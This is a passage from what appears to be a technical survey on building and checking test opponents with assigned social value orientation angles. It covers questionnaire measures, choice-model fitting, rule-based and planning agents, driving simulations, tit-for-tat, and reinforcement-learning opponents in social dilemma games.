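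The slider has a further problem for anyone testing software. People often choose splits in the middle of a line, but an opponent with a linear reward always goes to one end, except when it is exactly indifferent. It can therefore produce only seven scores:

| Assigned angle | Slider score |
|---|---|
| −90° to −23.2° | −16.3° |
| −23.2° to 0° | −7.8° |
| 0° to 22.4° | 7.8° |
| 22.4° to 23.2° | 28.6° |
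| 23.2° to 45° | 37.1° |
| 45° to 66.8° | 52.9° |
| 66.8° to 90° | 61.4° |

An opponent assigned 30° should score 37.1°, so a score of exactly 30° means it isn't following its formula. Opponents at 10° and 20° get the same score as each other. So do a mildly hostile opponent at −30° and a severely hostile one at −75°, which makes the ring measure the better choice for hostile opponents.

Random answers can also look like a preference. An agent that picks splits at random keeps 80 and gives 62.5 on average, which corresponds to an angle of 22.6°, just inside the prosocial range. Murphy and colleagues therefore check that answers are transitive, meaning that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. In their study, 98% of people passed this check on the slider, but only 55% of the same people gave consistent answers on the ring. A second check measures the length of the arrow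 from the centre to the agent's average split, which is shorter when inconsistent choices cancel out. De Matos Fernandes, Bakker and Dijkstra (2022), in *Assessing the test-retest reliability of the social value orientation slider measure*, reject arrows shorter than 35. The random agent's average split gives a length of 32.5, although a single run could exceed the limit by chance.

The six main items also don't separate a taste for equality from a taste for large totals. A prosocial person who always minimises the gap scores 37.48°, almost the same as a linear opponent at 30°. Nine optional items separate the two preferences. One offers a range of splits from 100 for the chooser and 50 for the other to 70 for the chooser and 100 for the other. Someone who wants the largest total picks 70 and 100, while someone who wants equality picks a point near 81 each. An evaluator who has built an inequity-averse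 opponent should include these items, because an opponent without that aversion could get a similar main score.

### How steady the scores are

Murphy and colleagues gave 56 people two of these tests in each of three weekly sessions, though not everyone attended all three. On the second attempt, 70% got the same label as before from the triple-dominance test, 68% from the ring test and 89% from the slider test. The angles from the two attempts correlated at 0.915 for the slider and 0.599 for the ring. This comparison slightly favours the slider because its two attempts were one week apart, while the ring's were two weeks apart.

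Larger and longer studies have found lower test-retest reliability for the slider. De Matos Fernandes and colleagues gave it to 495 Dutch people every month for six months. Correlations between pairs of months ranged from 0.66 to 0.84, and people's angles changed by an average of 3.4° to 5.0° from one month to the next. About 12% of people changed label each month, mostly those near a boundary, which is a good reason to report the angle. They also cite an earlier three-month comparison by Bakker and Dijkstra, in which 78% of people kept their slider label, 71% their ring label and 67% their triple-dominance label.

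Participants in the Dutch study were not paid according to their answers, which may matter. In a 2018 study cited by de Matos Fernandes and colleagues, two slider tests a week apart correlated at 0.75 without such payments and 0.35 with them. The paid group had only 62 people, so the difference could be partly due to chance.

These figures describe people, and an evaluator can't assume that they hold for software. A deterministic opponent with no memory will repeat its answers exactly, however badly they match its assigned angle. For an opponent that chooses with some randomness, the evaluator has to repeat the test with different random seeds.

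### When the opponent can't take a questionnaire

A language model can read the slider's questions, though Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* that its answers shift with the type of prompt and the order of the options. A trained game-playing agent can't read or answer a question about dividing 100 francs, because it takes in only game data, such as the pixels of an orchard or the payoffs of a two-player game, and outputs only moves.

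One solution is to insert the choices into the agent's own game. Zuckerman and colleagues did this for agents that students had written to play a long series of games with two players, two actions and randomly drawn payoffs. They used the ring because each of its questions has exactly two options. Both players face the same question, and each receives what it takes for itself plus what the other gives it. For the sample question, with A standing for 26 and 97 and B for 38 and 92, the agent's payoffs are:

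| | Other player chooses A | Other player chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent chooses A | 123 | 118 |
| Agent chooses B | 135 | 130 |

Whatever the other player does, choosing B raises the agent's payoff by 12 and lowers the other player's by 5. A linear agent's answer therefore doesn't depend on what it expects the other player to do, just as in the original questionnaire. An inequity-averse agent's answer might, because the other player's move affects who ends up ahead. Zuckerman and colleagues rescaled the payoffs to between 0 and 9, the range the agents expected, and tried the method on simple agents with known preferences. The method gave 0° for an agent that maximised its own worst-case payoff, −90° for one that minimised the other player's best-case payoff, and 45° for a prosocial one. They also repeated the measurement after varying numbers of rounds, because an agent's para-SVO can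 change during play.

In a game played on a map, the evaluator could keep the partner still and place the agent where one path leads to apples for itself and another leads to apples for its partner. But the agent may never have seen a motionless partner in training, so it could respond to the unfamiliar situation instead of the payoffs.

A simpler method is to count the actions that help or harm others. In Externality Mushrooms, the evaluator could record how often an agent eats a blue mushroom, which benefits only the other players, when a red one is equally close. The count is limited to these cases because an agent that is mostly near blue mushrooms will eat many of them whatever it prefers. The count also depends on skill, and it doesn't translate directly into an angle. For an opponent that averages the other players' payoffs, a high count mainly shows that its angle is above 79.4°.

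### Fitting a choice model

A third method works backwards from the agent's choices to the angles that could have produced them. It needs a rule that connects preference to choice and allows for mistakes. The usual one is logistic. Suppose an opponent can pay a cost of c points to give its partner b points. Under the linear reward, helping changes its utility by b sin θ − c cos θ, and the rule is:

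probability of helping = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b sin θ − c cos θ) / τ))

The temperature τ sets how random the opponent's choices are. Near zero, the opponent almost always picks the better option, and as τ grows, its choices approach a 50/50 split.

Imagine that an opponent makes four choices. It pays 1 to give 4 and pays 2 to give 4, but it refuses to pay 3 to give 4 or to pay 4 to give 3. If it never makes mistakes, its angle must lie between 26.6° and 36.9°, where the second choice is worth making and the third isn't. With τ = 1, many more angles could have produced this record:

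| Angle | Probability of all four choices |
|---|---|
| 0° | 3% |
| 15° | 12% |
| 30° | 24% |
| 45° | 16% |
| 60° | 4% |

The best fit is 32°, but the usual approximate 95% interval runs from about 2° to 60°, so four noisy choices barely rule out a selfish opponent. A hundred choices in the same mix would narrow the interval to about 6° either side of the estimate. An evaluator who doesn't know τ has to estimate it from the same choices, and usually needs more of them.

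The choice of questions matters as much as their number. The most useful questions have large stakes and bring the opponent close to indifference, because a small difference in angle then greatly changes the probability of helping. An evaluator would learn very little about whether an opponent is at 30° or 45° by asking it to give up 1 so that the other player gets 40, since an opponent at either angle would almost always accept.

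### Payoffs are not preferences

An angle calculated directly from the players' final points, without the model, is an unreliable measure of one player's social preference because those points depend on everybody's choices. In Madhushani and colleagues' version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish player always defects. With a generous partner, it gets 5 and the partner gets 0, so the realised angle is 0°. With another selfish player, each gets 1, and the same formula gives 45°, the angle of someone who weighs both players equally. The selfish player defects in both games, and the uneven split in the first comes from its partner's generosity.

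The mistake would be easy to make when testing the target-angle opponents described in the previous section, because their reward contains this ratio. An evaluator who trained a 45° opponent among defectors and then confirmed that its payoffs were equal would learn almost nothing about it. A choice model avoids the problem by comparing the option the opponent took with the one it turned down, given what the other player did or was likely to do.

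### Choices that reveal nothing

Some games can't reveal a preference no matter how long the opponent plays, because many angles lead to the same action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, a thousand rounds of cooperation would show only that a linear opponent's angle is above the threshold.

Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) encountered this overlap in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, when they built computer-controlled characters with fixed preferences. In their study, 83 people watched the characters choose between two splits and predicted what each would do next. Three of the characters had preferences equivalent to angles of 45°, 0° and −45°. The table shows which of these three accept each change in the two players' payoffs.

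| Change for self, other | Utilitarian (45°) | Selfish (0°) | Competitive (−45°) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2, +4 | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |
| +2, +4 | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |
| +4, +2 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| +4, −2 | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

The first two questions are enough to tell these three apart, but the last two are not, however many times they are repeated. The last question is particularly easy to misread, because accepting harms the other player and so looks hostile, but the utilitarian also accepts because the total rises by 2.

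Splits of a fixed sum cannot always separate altruism from a dislike of inequality. When a player who is ahead gives away a point, the partner gains and the gap shrinks, so either preference could explain the gift. Stanley and colleagues therefore drew all four payoffs in each choice at random from 1 to 5, which gives 625 combinations. Some are useless on their own, such as a choice between 3 each and 3 each, but together they cover a wide range of trade-offs.

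### Separating several motives

Stanley and colleagues use these choices to estimate four motives at once: self-interest, altruism, envy and guilt. Their Utility Bayesian Model gives each its own weight. Leaving aside some exponents, the utility of a split is:

utility = self-interest × own payoff + altruism × other's payoff − envy × (amount behind) − guilt × (amount ahead)

The model starts with a probability for each combination of weights. After each choice, it uses the logistic rule to calculate the chance that a player with those weights would have made that choice, multiplies each probability by that chance, and rescales the results to sum to one. Combinations that fit the choices better become more probable. This gives an evaluator a range of plausible preferences as well as a best guess.

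To test the method, Stanley and colleagues simulated 945 pairs, each with a chooser that had an assigned altruism weight and an observer that tried to infer it. After 24 choices, the observers' estimates had a correlation of 0.886 with the assigned weights. The correlation was 0.93 to 0.95 for the most consistent choosers and 0.80 to 0.84 for the noisiest. These results are encouraging, but a high correlation mainly shows that the estimates are in the right order. If every estimate were half the true value, the correlation would be perfect, but an evaluator checking a particular opponent would still get the wrong weight. The simulated choosers also differed only in altruism and noise, with self-interest fixed and no envy or guilt.

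Estimating all four weights together is harder, and without the exponents it's impossible. Suppose one player has self-interest 1, altruism 0, envy 0.3 and guilt 0.3, and another has self-interest 0.7, altruism 0.3, envy 0.6 and guilt 0. Both value a split of 5 for themselves and 1 for their partner at 3.8, and the reverse split at −0.2. They also agree on the value of every other split, so no choice could distinguish the guilty player from the altruistic one. We can estimate only how much weight a player puts on the partner's payoff when ahead and when behind, which are ρ and σ in Charness and Rabin's formula.

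Exponents break the tie by making large differences count more or less than proportionally. The estimates of altruism and guilt then depend on having the right exponents. Stanley and colleagues compared 526 versions of the formula on the choices and predictions of 73 people, who gave about 120 responses each. The best version had seven parameters: the four weights and three exponents. In simulations with the same number of players, their procedure reliably picked out the true formula once each player had made more than 76 decisions. But a second formula, which judges payoffs as gains or losses relative to the midpoint of 3, fitted 37 of the 73 real participants better.

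The results for people show how much a measured weight depends on which other terms the formula includes. Most participants valued a stranger's payoff, but they weighted their own about nine times as heavily. Taken alone, those two weights correspond to an angle of about 6°, far below the average slider score of 28.4° in the Dutch study. The two studies used different people and tasks, but part of the gap may arise because the model counts a dislike of being ahead separately, as guilt, while the slider includes it in the angle. Participants also disliked being ahead more than being behind, the opposite of what Fehr and Schmidt assume.

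For an opponent with a linear reward, the evaluator can start by fitting a single angle. Fitting separate weights for being ahead and being behind is a sensible check, since a large difference would mean that the opponent had learned something other than its assigned preference.

### The acceptance check

Before using an opponent in a test, the evaluator should compare its assigned and measured angles in games that weren't used to build it. An opponent trained at 45° in one Prisoner's Dilemma may have learned only to press the first button. That habit would produce a poor fit in new games where the generous action is sometimes the second button and the thresholds fall on both sides of 45°. A policy that can't take new payoffs as input can't pass this check, so the evaluator can claim only that its behaviour in the original game is consistent with a range of angles, such as anything above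 33.7°.

The measured angle also needs an error bar. A stricter rule than checking that the interval contains the assigned angle is to set a tolerance around that angle in advance and accept the opponent only if the whole interval falls within it. Under the weaker rule, a test with very little data would pass almost any opponent. For example, the 2° to 60° interval above, calculated from four choices, contains 15°, 30° and 45°.

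An evaluator can use the thresholds of the planned test to judge how wide the tolerance can be. An opponent assigned 30° is 3.7° below the point where it would start cooperating with cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so an error of 4° could change its behaviour. Narrowing the interval to 3.7° on either side would take about 230 choices like those in the example, and more if the estimate isn't centred on 30°. An evaluator who can't collect that many could assign 24° instead, which leaves almost 10° on either side before the behaviour changes.

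Choices from the same episode tend to resemble one another, so treating them as independent makes the error bar too small. The evaluator can avoid this by resampling whole episodes when calculating the error bar. If the evaluator uses the slider, they should compare the result with the score a perfect opponent would get, such as 37.1° for an assigned angle of 30°.

It also helps to run the check on a selfish script and a random agent first. The script should measure near 0°, and the random agent should fail. If both behave as expected but the new opponent misses its assigned angle, the evaluator can discard it or, if its choices are consistent enough to fit an angle, relabel it with the angle measured.

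## Opponents that follow a written rule

An opponent is easiest to check when the evaluator can predict every move it will make. The simplest way to build one is to write a short program that takes the payoffs and an assigned angle and returns an action. The program needs no training, and anyone with the code can reproduce its play exactly.

### The constant-SVO agent

Zuckerman and colleagues wrote such a program to probe how other agents respond to different company, and called it a constant-SVO agent. It has no memory. In each round, it picks the action that maximises

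expected own payoff × cos x + expected payoff of the other player × sin x

where x is the assigned angle. To work out the expected payoffs, the agent assumes that the other player picks each of its two actions half the time, whatever that player has done so far. This gives the opponent a fixed belief to go with its fixed angle.

In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, cooperating earns the agent 3 or 0, an average of 1.5, and earns the other player 3 or 5, an average of 4. Defecting earns the agent an average of 3 and the other player an average of 0.5. Cooperating therefore lowers the agent's average payoff by 1.5 points and raises the other player's by 3.5, so the agent cooperates when tan x is above 1.5/3.5, or when x is above about 23.2°.

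This threshold lies between the two found earlier, 14.0° for a partner known to defect and 33.7° for one known to cooperate. The agent averages the costs and gains of those two cases, so its ratio of cost to gain, 3/7, must fall between their ratios, 1/4 and 2/3.

A constant-SVO agent at 30° will keep cooperating with a focal agent that always cooperates, although its formula would favour defecting if it used the record of past moves. An evaluator who fits an angle to the agent's choices has to use the same 50/50 belief about the partner's move. A fit that assumed the agent knew its partner's move would put the angle above 33.7°, and the evaluator might reject an opponent that was working correctly.

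At three familiar angles, the rule reduces to a single comparison. In a symmetric game, the agent's payoff is a if both players choose the first action, b if only the agent does, c if only the other player does, and d if neither does.

| Assigned angle | Chooses the first action when |
|---|---|
| 45° | a is greater than d |
| 0° | a + b is greater than c + d |
| −45° | b is greater than c |

Zuckerman and colleagues collected agents from students, some of whom had written the last of these rules themselves as a simple way to be competitive.

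The rule can also make agents with different SVO angles play identically. In the versions of Chicken and the Stag Hunt used earlier, a + b equals c + d, so a selfish constant-SVO agent is indifferent and the evaluator must specify how it breaks ties. Agents at every angle from just above 0° to 90° always give way in Chicken and always hunt stag in the Stag Hunt. Changing the payoffs from round to round reveals the differences between them. For instance, if a, b, c and d are 5, 0, 7 and 4, the threshold is 36.9°, so an agent at 30° defects and one at 45° cooperates.

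The 50/50 belief is only one option. In *The Life Game*, Cheng, Zuckerman and colleagues consider a selfish player in a version of Chicken where both players get 4 if both swerve, both get 0 if neither does, and if only one swerves, that player gets 3 and the other gets 5. If the player expects the other to do it as much harm as possible, it swerves to be sure of 3. If it expects the other to be as helpful as possible, it goes straight to get 5. If it holds the 50/50 belief, it swerves, because swerving earns 3.5 on average and going straight earns 2.5. All three versions would get the same score on the ring measure, because the best answer to each of its questions doesn't depend on what the other player does. An evaluator should therefore report the belief along with the angle.

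### Opponents that plan ahead

A board game has no payoff matrix to read off at each move, so the opponent has to search a game tree. It lists the possible moves, the replies to them, and so on to a chosen depth, then scores the resulting positions for every player and works backwards. Wilson, Zuckerman and Nau (2011), in *Modeling Social Preferences in Multi-player Games*, add social preferences to this procedure. Their program multiplies the scores by a table of weights like Baker's, with entries between −1 and 1, before working backwards. At each turn in the tree, the player to move then picks the move that gives it the highest weighted score.

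In their example, player 2 can move to a position worth 6 to player 1 and 4 to itself, or to one worth 3 to player 1 and 5 to itself. If player 2 is selfish, it chooses the second. If it puts a weight of 0.5 on player 1's score, it values the positions at 7 and 6.5, so it chooses the first. Player 1 would expect 6 from this branch if it knew player 2 used this weight, but only 3 if it assumed player 2 was selfish.

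Two older search methods are special cases. Max-n assumes that every player cares only about its own score. Paranoid search assumes that all the other players care only about lowering the searching player's score, which is an angle of −90° towards that player.

Wilson and colleagues tested the idea in four-player Quoridor, a race across a board in which players can put up walls to slow one another down. Their set-up is close to what this kind of evaluation needs. They assigned random social preferences to three opponents, then had each search method play those same three from the same seat. In 500 games at each search depth, the program that knew its opponents' preferences won significantly more often than Max-n or Paranoid search at depths beyond two moves. A version that estimated those preferences from each player's last five moves did about as well. The assigned preferences were therefore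 detectable in the opponents' play, even though the opponents looked only one move ahead.

Opponents that plan should all search to the same depth, whatever their angle, because search depth is a kind of skill. The table of weights also needs a row for the focal agent, whose preference the evaluator doesn't know. The simplest solution is to have every opponent assume that the focal agent is selfish, and to state that assumption.

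Wilson and colleagues prove that scoring positions too coarsely can cancel the effect of a social preference. If a program scores positions in whole points from 0 to 9, an opponent that puts a weight of 0.1 on one other player's score gains at most 0.9 by helping, so it never gives up a point of its own to do so. It plays like a selfish opponent except when two moves give it the same score, so a preference this mild needs finer scores to affect its other choices.

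### Cars with an assigned angle

Planning opponents of this kind have come closest to practical testing in driving. *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, 2019) gives each car the linear reward. The rewards cover things like comfort, delay and distance from other cars, and the researchers estimated them from recordings of US highway traffic. The program then plans the cars' paths together, looking for a set that forms an equilibrium.

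Schwarting and colleagues designed their model to help a self-driving car predict what the people around it will do, but it can also drive the other cars in a simulation. In one of their simulations, a self-driving car waits to turn left across oncoming traffic. Two selfish cars drive straight on, and then an altruistic one slows down and opens a gap.

They also tried to recover a simulated car's assigned angle, 80°, from its movements. The estimate was poor while the two cars barely interacted. It quickly settled on the true value once they were competing for the same stretch of road, then drifted off again after the merge. An acceptance check for a driving opponent should therefore use only the moments when two cars are in each other's way.

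Recordings of 92 merges by real drivers give the model some support. Treating the drivers as selfish but responsive to one another cut the error in predicted positions by 5% compared with a model in which nobody responds. Giving each driver the best-fitting fixed angle cut it by 18%, and re-estimating the angle throughout the merge cut it by 25%. An opponent with a constant angle therefore imitates a human driver better than a selfish opponent does, though it misses some of what people do. The fitted angle may also reflect factors other than concern for others, such as hurry or inattention.

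Sun, Zhang and colleagues, at Tongji University, put a similar social setting into the cars that surround an automated vehicle in tests. A more elaborate successor comes from Tian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SocialDriveGen*. A model that can interpret images picks two cars from a real traffic scene and proposes an interaction, such as a contested lane change. A language model turns the proposal into a task reward. A third model then generates all the cars' paths together, starting from random noise and favouring high-reward candidates at each step. The reward, where φ is the assigned angle and λ sets how much the social part counts, is:

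reward = λ × (own safety and comfort × cos φ + other's safety and comfort × sin φ) + own task reward

Tian and colleagues leave out the other driver's task because a driver usually can't see where someone else is trying to go. That seems right, but it changes what the angle means. A driver at 45° in their model weighs the other driver's safety and comfort equally with its own but also counts its own task, so it is more selfish than a 45° opponent with the ordinary linear reward.

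They held λ at 1 and varied the angle. A close encounter is a scenario in which the cars came within four seconds of colliding on their current course.

| Angle | Scenarios with a close encounter | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| 45° | 63.6% | 0.48 |
| 0° | 67.3% | 0.37 |
| −45° | 72.7% | 0.31 |

The results fall in the hoped-for order, but the effect is small. All the percentages in the paper are consistent with a set of 55 scenarios. If that was the number, the gap between the friendliest and the most hostile driver is five scenarios, which could easily be chance. At 0°, lowering the other setting, λ, from 1 to 0.3 raised the task reward from 0.37 to 0.69. This is a larger effect than the angle had, so an evaluator who reported only the angle would omit the setting that matters more to how well the driver does its job. The experiments also measure only the generated traffic and don't test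 a driving system in it.

### Tit-for-tat and other fixed strategies

Many test opponents have no utility function and follow programs that specify a response to each thing the partner might do. Tit-for-tat is the usual choice, partly because of its record. In the early 1980s, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and had every pair play 200 rounds. Cheng and colleagues recount that tit-for-tat won this tournament and a second one. Grim trigger, a harsher rule, cooperates until its partner defects once, then defects in every round after that.

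A written rule fully controls an opponent's behaviour but doesn't tie it to a particular preference. A selfish agent can play tit-for-tat to keep its partner cooperating, and a kind one can play it to avoid being exploited. Cheng and colleagues build both tit-for-tat and grim trigger from a single cooperative agent that aims for a high joint payoff but tracks how far it trusts its partner. One setting controls how many cooperative moves it takes to restore lost trust. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent plays tit-for-tat if one move is enough and grim trigger if no number is.

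Tit-for-tat also can't pass the acceptance check from the previous section, because its moves don't depend on the payoffs. The accurate label for such an opponent is its rule, so a sound result would read "The focal agent earned 2.8 a round with tit-for-tat" rather than "with a prosocial partner."

Strategies that copy moves also depend on all players agreeing which move is cooperative. Cheng and colleagues give an example in which the game changes between rounds and one player will hunt stag but won't cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the Prisoner's Dilemma comes first, that player defects, a tit-for-tat partner responds by hunting hare in the next round's Stag Hunt, and the two can fall into a string of retaliations that neither wanted. Their agent avoids this by ranking games from type 1 to type 4 by the risk of cooperating. The Stag Hunt is type 1 and the Prisoner's Dilemma is type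 3. A defection in a type 3 game lowers the agent's trust from 4 to 2, so it stops cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma but still hunts stag.

Even rare noise can lower scores against these opponents. Suppose a tit-for-tat opponent makes the wrong move in a small share of rounds and the focal agent plays strict tit-for-tat. After a single slip, the two take turns defecting and average 2.5 points a round instead of 3. As slips accumulate, the pair spends equal time in all four outcomes and averages 2.25, however rare the slips are. An evaluator could mistake this low score, which the noise causes, for hostility in the focal agent. The pair can recover if the opponent overlooks some defections at random. With grim trigger, one slip by either side ends cooperation for the rest of the episode.

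Cheng and colleagues found that, against agents written by students, unforgiving strategies did better than ones resembling tit-for-tat. But an evaluator needs an opponent that is informative more than one that wins. With grim trigger, an evaluator can see whether the focal agent ever defects, but grim trigger then defects in every remaining round, so those rounds add little information. Tit-for-tat gives the agent repeated chances to restore cooperation, and whether the agent takes them is often more interesting.

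### Where written rules stop working

A written rule is probably the best place to start for a small game with known payoffs. The evaluator can list the correct action for every payoff matrix and compare the list with the log, which catches mistakes such as swapping the two players' payoffs. Opponents at different angles run the same code with one number changed, so there are no training differences to control for.

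Rules are harder to write for larger games. Even in Quoridor, Wilson and colleagues had to restrict walls to a small area around the pawns to keep the number of moves manageable. In a game like Clean Up, where a player sees pixels and takes hundreds of small steps, nobody can write down in advance what each step is worth to every player. Natural language is even harder to cover with a rule. In a bargaining game, a rule can pick a number of coins, and the evaluator can attach a stock message to that choice, but the rule can't produce a reply if the focal agent asks a question or proposes a deal.

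A focal agent may also work out which rule its opponent follows. Zuckerman and colleagues entered two fixed rules in a tournament with 28 students' agents, one maximising the joint payoff and the other its own worst-case payoff. Both earned less as the games grew longer, which the researchers attributed to agents that modelled their opponents and learned to exploit any that never adapted. Sometimes the evaluator wants to know whether an agent will exploit a generous partner, but the result is less useful if the agent has only recognised a famous strategy. A language model has very likely read a lot about tit-for-tat, and if it identifies the strategy, it can recall the best reply without having any view about how to treat a partner. Leaving actions unlabelled and changing the payoffs every round makes recognition harder but doesn't rule it out.

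For these reasons, many evaluators train their opponents instead. In driving, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained test vehicles that each have an SVO and a limit on how many steps of "what will they expect me to do" they reason through. *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity* (2025) describes a trained vehicle with one setting that ranges from self-interested to adversarial, and *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) uses a single trained policy to produce aggressive, normal and cautious traffic.

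## Opponents trained by reinforcement learning

When a game is too large for an evaluator to write a rule for how the opponent plays, the evaluator can train the opponent instead. The evaluator specifies the reward, and a learning algorithm finds moves that earn it. The opponent is usually a neural network that takes in observations, such as the part of the map around it, and outputs an action. At first it acts almost at random. After each batch of play, the algorithm adjusts the network so that actions followed by more reward than expected become more likely.

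To build each opponent, the evaluator assigns it an angle, transforms its reward to match, chooses its training partners, and trains it. The evaluator then freezes the network to stop it learning and checks its behaviour against the assigned angle. This check is needed because the angle determines only the reward, and two opponents with the same angle can play quite differently depending on their training partners and on chance.

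### Setting the angle and the reward

In a small game, the evaluator can calculate the angles at which behaviour changes. A game like Clean Up, where players must leave the apples to clean a river, has no payoff matrix to calculate from, but the evaluator can find the change through training. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* describes a method that first trains selfish agents, then has them exchange a growing share of their rewards until their policies become collective. An evaluator could raise the angle gradually, as in this method, and place opponents on both sides of the change. However, the whole group becomes more generous together in this procedure, so a single generous opponent among selfish players might change at a different angle.

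Timing affects formulas that compare players in repeated Chicken, and it can matter even more in long games. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) trained inequity-averse agents in Clean Up using a running total of each agent's recent rewards. With a strong penalty for being ahead, these agents stopped eating apples altogether. The researchers say this happened because an agent that has just eaten looks far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though apples are about to grow for the cleaner.

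They dealt with this by adding an estimate of what each agent would earn next. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, also use expected future returns in a reward that combines altruism with fairness. But when Mohamed and colleagues limited each agent's view to a 15 × 15 window, the estimates became misleading and cooperation among the inequity-averse agents collapsed.

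An opponent's behavior also depends on the actions the game allows. In Commons Harvest, where apples regrow only if players leave some uneaten, each player has a beam that takes 1 point from the player who fires it and 50 from whoever it hits. An agent that dislikes being behind therefore has a reason to fire at whoever is ahead. Mohamed and colleagues' inequity-averse agents averaged a group total of −1,935 when they could see everyone's true rewards. An evaluator who used them as "fair-minded" opponents would in practice be testing against nearly hostile ones.

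The effective SVO angle also depends on whether the formula counts the agent's own reward twice. Mohamed and colleagues add the SVO term to the agent's ordinary objective. In one of their settings, the term has an angle of 60° and a weight of 5, so the agent's own score gets a total weight of 1 + 5 cos 60° = 3.5 and the others' average gets 5 sin 60° ≈ 4.3. Those weights correspond to an angle of about 51°. This angle applies to scores that the algorithm has rescaled, so it isn't directly comparable with an angle applied to points.

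### Self-play or mixed company

The simplest way to train an opponent is self-play. A generous opponent trained this way may never meet a defector, in which case nobody can predict what it will do when the focal agent defects. Self-play can also determine behavior that the angle doesn't specify. In the Stag Hunt, a selfish opponent does best by matching its partner, so it could learn to hunt either stag or hare, depending on what its copies happened to do early in training.

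The alternative is to train opponents with different angles together. McKee and colleagues compared uniform populations, in which every agent had the same angle, with mixed ones. They used Clean Up and HarvestPatch, a game in which a patch of apples never regrows once an agent eats its last apple. Each population had 30 agents, five of which played together in each 1,000-step episode. For each game, they trained 12 uniform populations (four each at 0°, 45° and 90°) and 80 mixed ones with average angles from 15° to 75°.

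The table gives the mean total reward of the group and an equality score, which is 1 when everyone earns the same and 0 when one agent gets everything.

| Population | HarvestPatch reward | HarvestPatch equality | Clean Up reward | Clean Up equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
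| Mixed, mean 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The low equality scores in the 90° rows matter most to somebody building opponents. The agents in these populations were all trained to prefer that others get the reward, but some agent still has to collect it. Most of them learned to do the work, and a few specialised in collecting the apples. An evaluator who picked an "altruist" at random from one of these populations could get an agent that spends the whole game collecting apples.

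The mixed populations with a mean of 75° largely avoided this split in Clean Up and earned more than three times as much as the uniform altruists. Across all settings, the median agent also earned more in mixed populations: 27.8 against 15.8 in HarvestPatch, and 14.4 against 4.2 in Clean Up. The lack of uniform populations at 60° or 75° weakens this evidence for mixing. The two kinds of population share only one mean, 45°, where mixing made little difference compared with the variation between populations.

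In Clean Up, groups of 45° agents earned almost nothing, much like groups of selfish agents. McKee and colleagues used the target-angle reward, which barely penalizes a group in which nobody cleans and nobody eats, because the shares are equal. As test opponents, these agents would be labeled prosocial without behaving that way.

Within a population, agents' behaviour did vary with their angle as intended. McKee and colleagues took one successful mixed population from each game, both with a mean angle of 75°, and recorded 100 episodes. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher angles more often spared the last apple in a patch and kept further away from other players. In Clean Up, they cleaned more and more often set off for the river while there were still apples to eat. The split of rewards was usually more selfish than the agents' assigned angles specified, but it depends on everybody's choices,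 so it is weak evidence about any one agent.

Mohamed and colleagues found the same division of labour in 2026. They gave five agents in Clean Up the same purely benevolent preference, under which each agent gains when the others' average reward rises. The group collected 1,530 apples, the most of any group they trained. The two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. The richest collected a third of the apples and hardly cleaned. Since all five agents had the same preference, differences in preference can't explain who ended up in which role.

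Changing partners every episode doesn't reliably prevent specialisation, since McKee and colleagues did so and their altruists still specialised. A better safeguard is to test each trained agent separately in the same situation, such as a dirty river with scripted partners that never clean. The evaluator can then reject any agent trained to be altruistic that goes to the orchard instead of cleaning.

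### Four angles in four games

Madhushani and colleagues trained opponents across a wider range of games. Three of the games were versions of the Stag Hunt, Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma played on a map. Each of the two players collects green resources, which stand for cooperation, and red ones, which stand for defection. When one player hits the other with a beam, the resources each is carrying determine both payoffs. A player with three green and one red counts as cooperating with probability 75%. Both players then start again with one resource of each colour. An episode lasts at least 1,000 steps, which is long enough for many encounters.

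The researchers used the linear reward and gave four agents angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°. In the five-player mushroom game, they added a fifth agent at 90°. Half the episodes were self-play and half put different agents together. They included mixed play because pure self-play skews what an agent learns to expect from its partner, and self-play because Melting Pot's tests can place two copies of an agent in the same game. Each agent trained on a billion frames. The researchers repeated the process with three random seeds, which fix the chance events in a training run, and then froze the agents.

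To test whether the angles changed behaviour, the researchers counted what each agent carried over 500 encounters. Agents with higher angles carried a larger share of cooperative resources, whereas four selfish agents trained the same way all carried similar mixtures. In the mushroom game, agents with low or negative angles ate mostly red mushrooms, which reward only the eater. Some also ate orange ones, which take 0.1 points from the eater and destroy red mushrooms. Agents with high angles ate more blue mushrooms and more green ones, which reward every player.

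These counts show that the opponents differ, but not that each has its assigned preference. By the thresholds calculated earlier, linear opponents at −15° and 0° should always defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and those at 60° and 75° should always cooperate. The trained agents did learn either to always defect or to always cooperate, regardless of their partner, so the four angles produced only two kinds of opponent in that game.

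### What agents learned from playing them

Madhushani and colleagues then trained new agents, rewarded only for their own points, against the frozen opponents. Such an agent learns a best response, the policy that earns the most points against a given set of opponents. They compared this best response with a best response to the four selfish agents and recorded how both behaved with the unfamiliar partners in Melting Pot's test scenarios.

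In the Stag Hunt, agents trained with the varied opponents tended to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors. Agents trained with the selfish opponents defected against everyone, because those opponents had all learned to hunt hare. In Chicken, agents trained with the varied opponents learned to give way when their partner stood firm and to stand firm when their partner gave way. Agents trained with the selfish opponents sometimes gave way and sometimes stood firm, regardless of what their partner did.

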